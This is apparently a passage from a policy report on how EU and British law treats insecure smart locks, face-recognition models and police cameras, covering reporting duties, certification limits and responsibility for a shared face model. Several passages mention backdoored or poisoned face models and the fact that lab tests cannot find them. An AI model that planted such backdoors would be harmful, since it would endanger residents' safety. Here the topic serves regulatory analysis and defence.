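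The EU's radio equipment rules require makers to protect networks and personal data. A maker can usually assess its own product against the EN 18031 standard. But the European Commission doesn't accept meeting that standard as sufficient proof of compliance if the owner can leave the device without a password, as owners of the ZKTeco terminal could.

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for consumer devices that meet security criteria. The Federal Communications Commission approved the programme in 2024. UL Solutions, which the commission had chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025.

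### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product that connects to a device or network, whether sold to households or businesses. It also covers cloud services that the maker provides and the product needs to function. The Act lists biometric access readers, smart door locks and security cameras as "important" products, which face stricter checks.

From 11 December 2027, makers may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws. They must ship it with secure settings, protect data and commands against tampering, and supply free security updates, which install automatically unless the owner opts out. A terminal without a management password would probably break these rules, and so would a message server that sent every customer's alerts to anyone with an account. The requirements don't mention secure boot, trusted execution environments or attestation,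 and each maker chooses measures based on its own assessment of the product's risks.

Support must last at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If people can reasonably expect a lock to last ten years, the maker should support it for ten. Breaking the main duties can cost a company €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A lock maker may assess its own product if it fully applies an officially recognised standard. If no such standard exists, an outside body has to examine the product or the maker's quality system. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the standards organisation ETSI began approving 17 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act in August 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first publication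 to 18 November. Outside examination may therefore be common at first and become rarer as more standards appear.

Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed that the reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) are already in force and that the website for submitting reports is running. Unlike the rest of the Act, these duties also cover products that were already on the market. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a maker that learns of an attack on a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

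Makers must also report severe incidents and tell affected users. The theft of an update-signing key would presumably count as severe, since it could let an attacker run malicious code on customers' devices.

These duties begin only when the maker knows about an attack. If a researcher finds a flaw that nobody has exploited, the maker may report it but doesn't have to. If someone uses a backdoor in a face model, the maker may never find out, in which case the duties never begin.

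### Face recognition under the AI Act

The EU AI Act deals more directly with attacks on models. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must state the accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and adversarial examples. The Act doesn't set a maximum false match rate.

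These rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to remote face identification from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply.

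One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

Most face locks will probably escape the high-risk rules. The remote identification category covers systems that recognise people without their active involvement, and a resident normally walks up to a lock to be recognised. A lock's face model could also count as high-risk if it were a "safety component" of a product that needs outside assessment. The Omnibus limits that term to AI whose supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and excludes AI meant only for convenience. Whether a lock falls under the rules might therefore depend on whether its maker promises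 protection from burglars or sells face recognition only as a way to avoid carrying keys. No court can have settled this yet, because the rules for such products don't start until August 2028.

A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, if the maker's declaration shows the level of protection the AI Act requires. The product still has to meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness duties separately. Since the AI Act treats poisoning and adversarial examples as cybersecurity problems, a maker could cover both in that declaration. But the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements mention neither, so much will depend on what evidence the assessors ask for.

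### Police cameras in the EU and Britain

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

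These limits protect people's rights more than the system's security. A judge who approves a search for a kidnapped child doesn't check whether somebody has altered the model. The high-risk rules help guard against false watchlist entries and false matches by requiring two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. National lawmakers can exempt the police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

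British police work under human rights, equality and data protection law, along with national police guidance. The AI Act doesn't bind them. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also done too little to check the software for bias. Data protection law requires appropriate security for face data but doesn't prescribe any test for a tampered model.

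From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a dedicated legal framework for police use of face recognition, including a new oversight body. Until Parliament passes such a framework, police forces largely decide for themselves how to test a model, set its threshold and control its watchlist.

### What a test certificate measures

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the main international standard for testing liveness detection. It explains how to measure and report the attack and genuine-user error rates, but it sets no pass mark. Labels such as "Level 2" come from testing laboratories' own schemes. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If a laboratory tries one kind of mask 150 times and it never works, the true success rate could still be about 2%, because

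$$(1-0.02)^{150}\approx 5\%$$

The standard also leaves out attackers who feed false video in behind the camera. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers those attacks.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords, certifies biometric components after laboratories test them on people. The false match rate can be at most 1 in 10,000, and only a limited share of presentation attacks may succeed. That false match limit suits a phone with one owner but is far too loose for the 1,500-resident entrance described earlier.

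ISO/IEC 24745 sets much the same goals for stored templates as cancelable biometrics does. Templates should be hard to reverse or link, and easy to replace. The standard doesn't measure how well a particular product meets these goals. A buyer should therefore ask for test results, including for the case where an intruder has the key.

ETSI EN 303 645 covers the security of consumer devices in general. It has 13 groups of provisions, and Britain's law makes parts of the first three compulsory. Another group requires devices to check the data they receive, which should have stopped the QR code that opened the ZKTeco terminal. The standard covers how a device communicates with its cloud service, but it doesn't include an audit of the cloud itself, where Meari had one of its worst flaws. It also doesn't include a test of whether a face model recognises the right person.

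None of these tests is likely to reveal a backdoor, because the laboratory doesn't know the trigger.

A certificate also applies to the version the laboratory tested. If the maker installs a new face model a month later, the measured error rates may no longer hold. FIDO has a procedure for recertifying changed products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", but it first has to decide whether the new model counts as one.

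Certificates can also hide a shared supplier, since 20 brands might each hold one for a lock with the same model.

### Who must fix a white-label lock?

Suppose a Dutch company sells a face lock under its own name. A factory in China builds the lock, and another company outside the EU supplies the face model for this lock and the locks of 19 other brands. Each brand has sold 50,000 locks in the EU, all after December 2027. In March 2028, burglars start using a trick that works on the shared model.

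The Dutch company is legally the manufacturer because the lock carries its name, even if it has never written any code. The same applies to a company that assembles bought-in parts and sells the result under its own name, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidance on the Act. That guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

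Once the company learns of the burglaries, it has 24 hours to warn the Dutch cybersecurity response team and ENISA through the reporting website. It must also tell its customers how to protect themselves, for instance by switching to a code. It then has to report the flaw to the model's supplier and fix the locks without delay.

The company may not be able to repair the model, since only the supplier has the training pictures and the expertise. It can issue an update that raises the match threshold, requires a PIN or switches off face recognition. If none of this makes the lock compliant, the company may have to withdraw or recall it.

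If the model's supplier also sells the model in the EU as a separate product, it is a manufacturer under the Act, with its own duty to fix the flaw. If it only delivers the weights to the Chinese factory, the Act probably doesn't apply to it directly, and the Dutch company has to rely on its contracts.

After the Dutch company repairs its 50,000 locks, 950,000 locks from the other brands may still have the flaw. Each brand must repair its own, but the Act doesn't expressly require the first company to warn its competitors. National response teams share the report with each other and pass relevant information to the authorities that supervise products. Those authorities can ask each company who supplied it and request its software bill of materials, a list of the components in the product. The list must cover at least the main software components, but it is unclear whether every maker will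 include a file of model weights. Authorities could fail to trace the shared model because 20 brands list it under different names or don't list it at all.

For locks sold before 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the Dutch company to report the burglaries and warn users, but not to repair the locks unless someone had substantially modified them after that date. EU consumer law gives buyers some protection by making the shop responsible for the security updates a product needs, for as long as a customer can reasonably expect them.

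New EU liability rules apply to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect causes damage, both the brand and the maker of a component may have to pay. The rules cover property that is damaged or destroyed, so it is less clear whether a family could claim for stolen jewellery.

### The cost of the rules and the gaps in them

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and sets overly demanding requirements for high-risk systems. She considers the changes in the Omnibus more cosmetic than real, because they mainly provide more time. According to the Omnibus itself, missing standards and late national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected.

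Fixed costs fall hardest on small makers. If an outside examination costs €50,000 (an invented figure), it adds €1 to the price of each lock for a company that sells 50,000, but €25 for one that sells 2,000. The Cyber Resilience Act requires examiners to charge small companies less, but small brands may still buy a finished, certified lock from a large supplier. Each lock might then be more secure, but more locks would share the same face recognition model.

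In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts criticized the reporting duty, warning that reports of unfixed flaws would give governments information they could use for spying and would attract hackers. The final Act lets response teams delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances and restricts access to details of flaws that have no fix. A report of a face lock's flaw might be in the system weeks before the locks are safe, so the reporting website's security affects every fleet whose flaws are reported there.

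Civil liberties groups, including European Digital Rights, campaigned for a complete ban on live face recognition in public places and consider the AI Act's exceptions too broad. For security, the long exemption for existing police systems is a more serious gap. Makers can fairly complain that standards are missing, but a police force can record who changes a watchlist and check which model its cameras are running without waiting for a finished standard.

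A city can close some of these gaps through its contracts. Before buying 200 entrance panels, it could require the seller to name the model's developer, supply the fingerprint of every new version and report any flaw found in another brand's product that uses the same model. It could also refuse to pay for a new model until an independent laboratory has tested it. A single household lacks this bargaining power and depends on what the law requires and what the maker chooses to publish.
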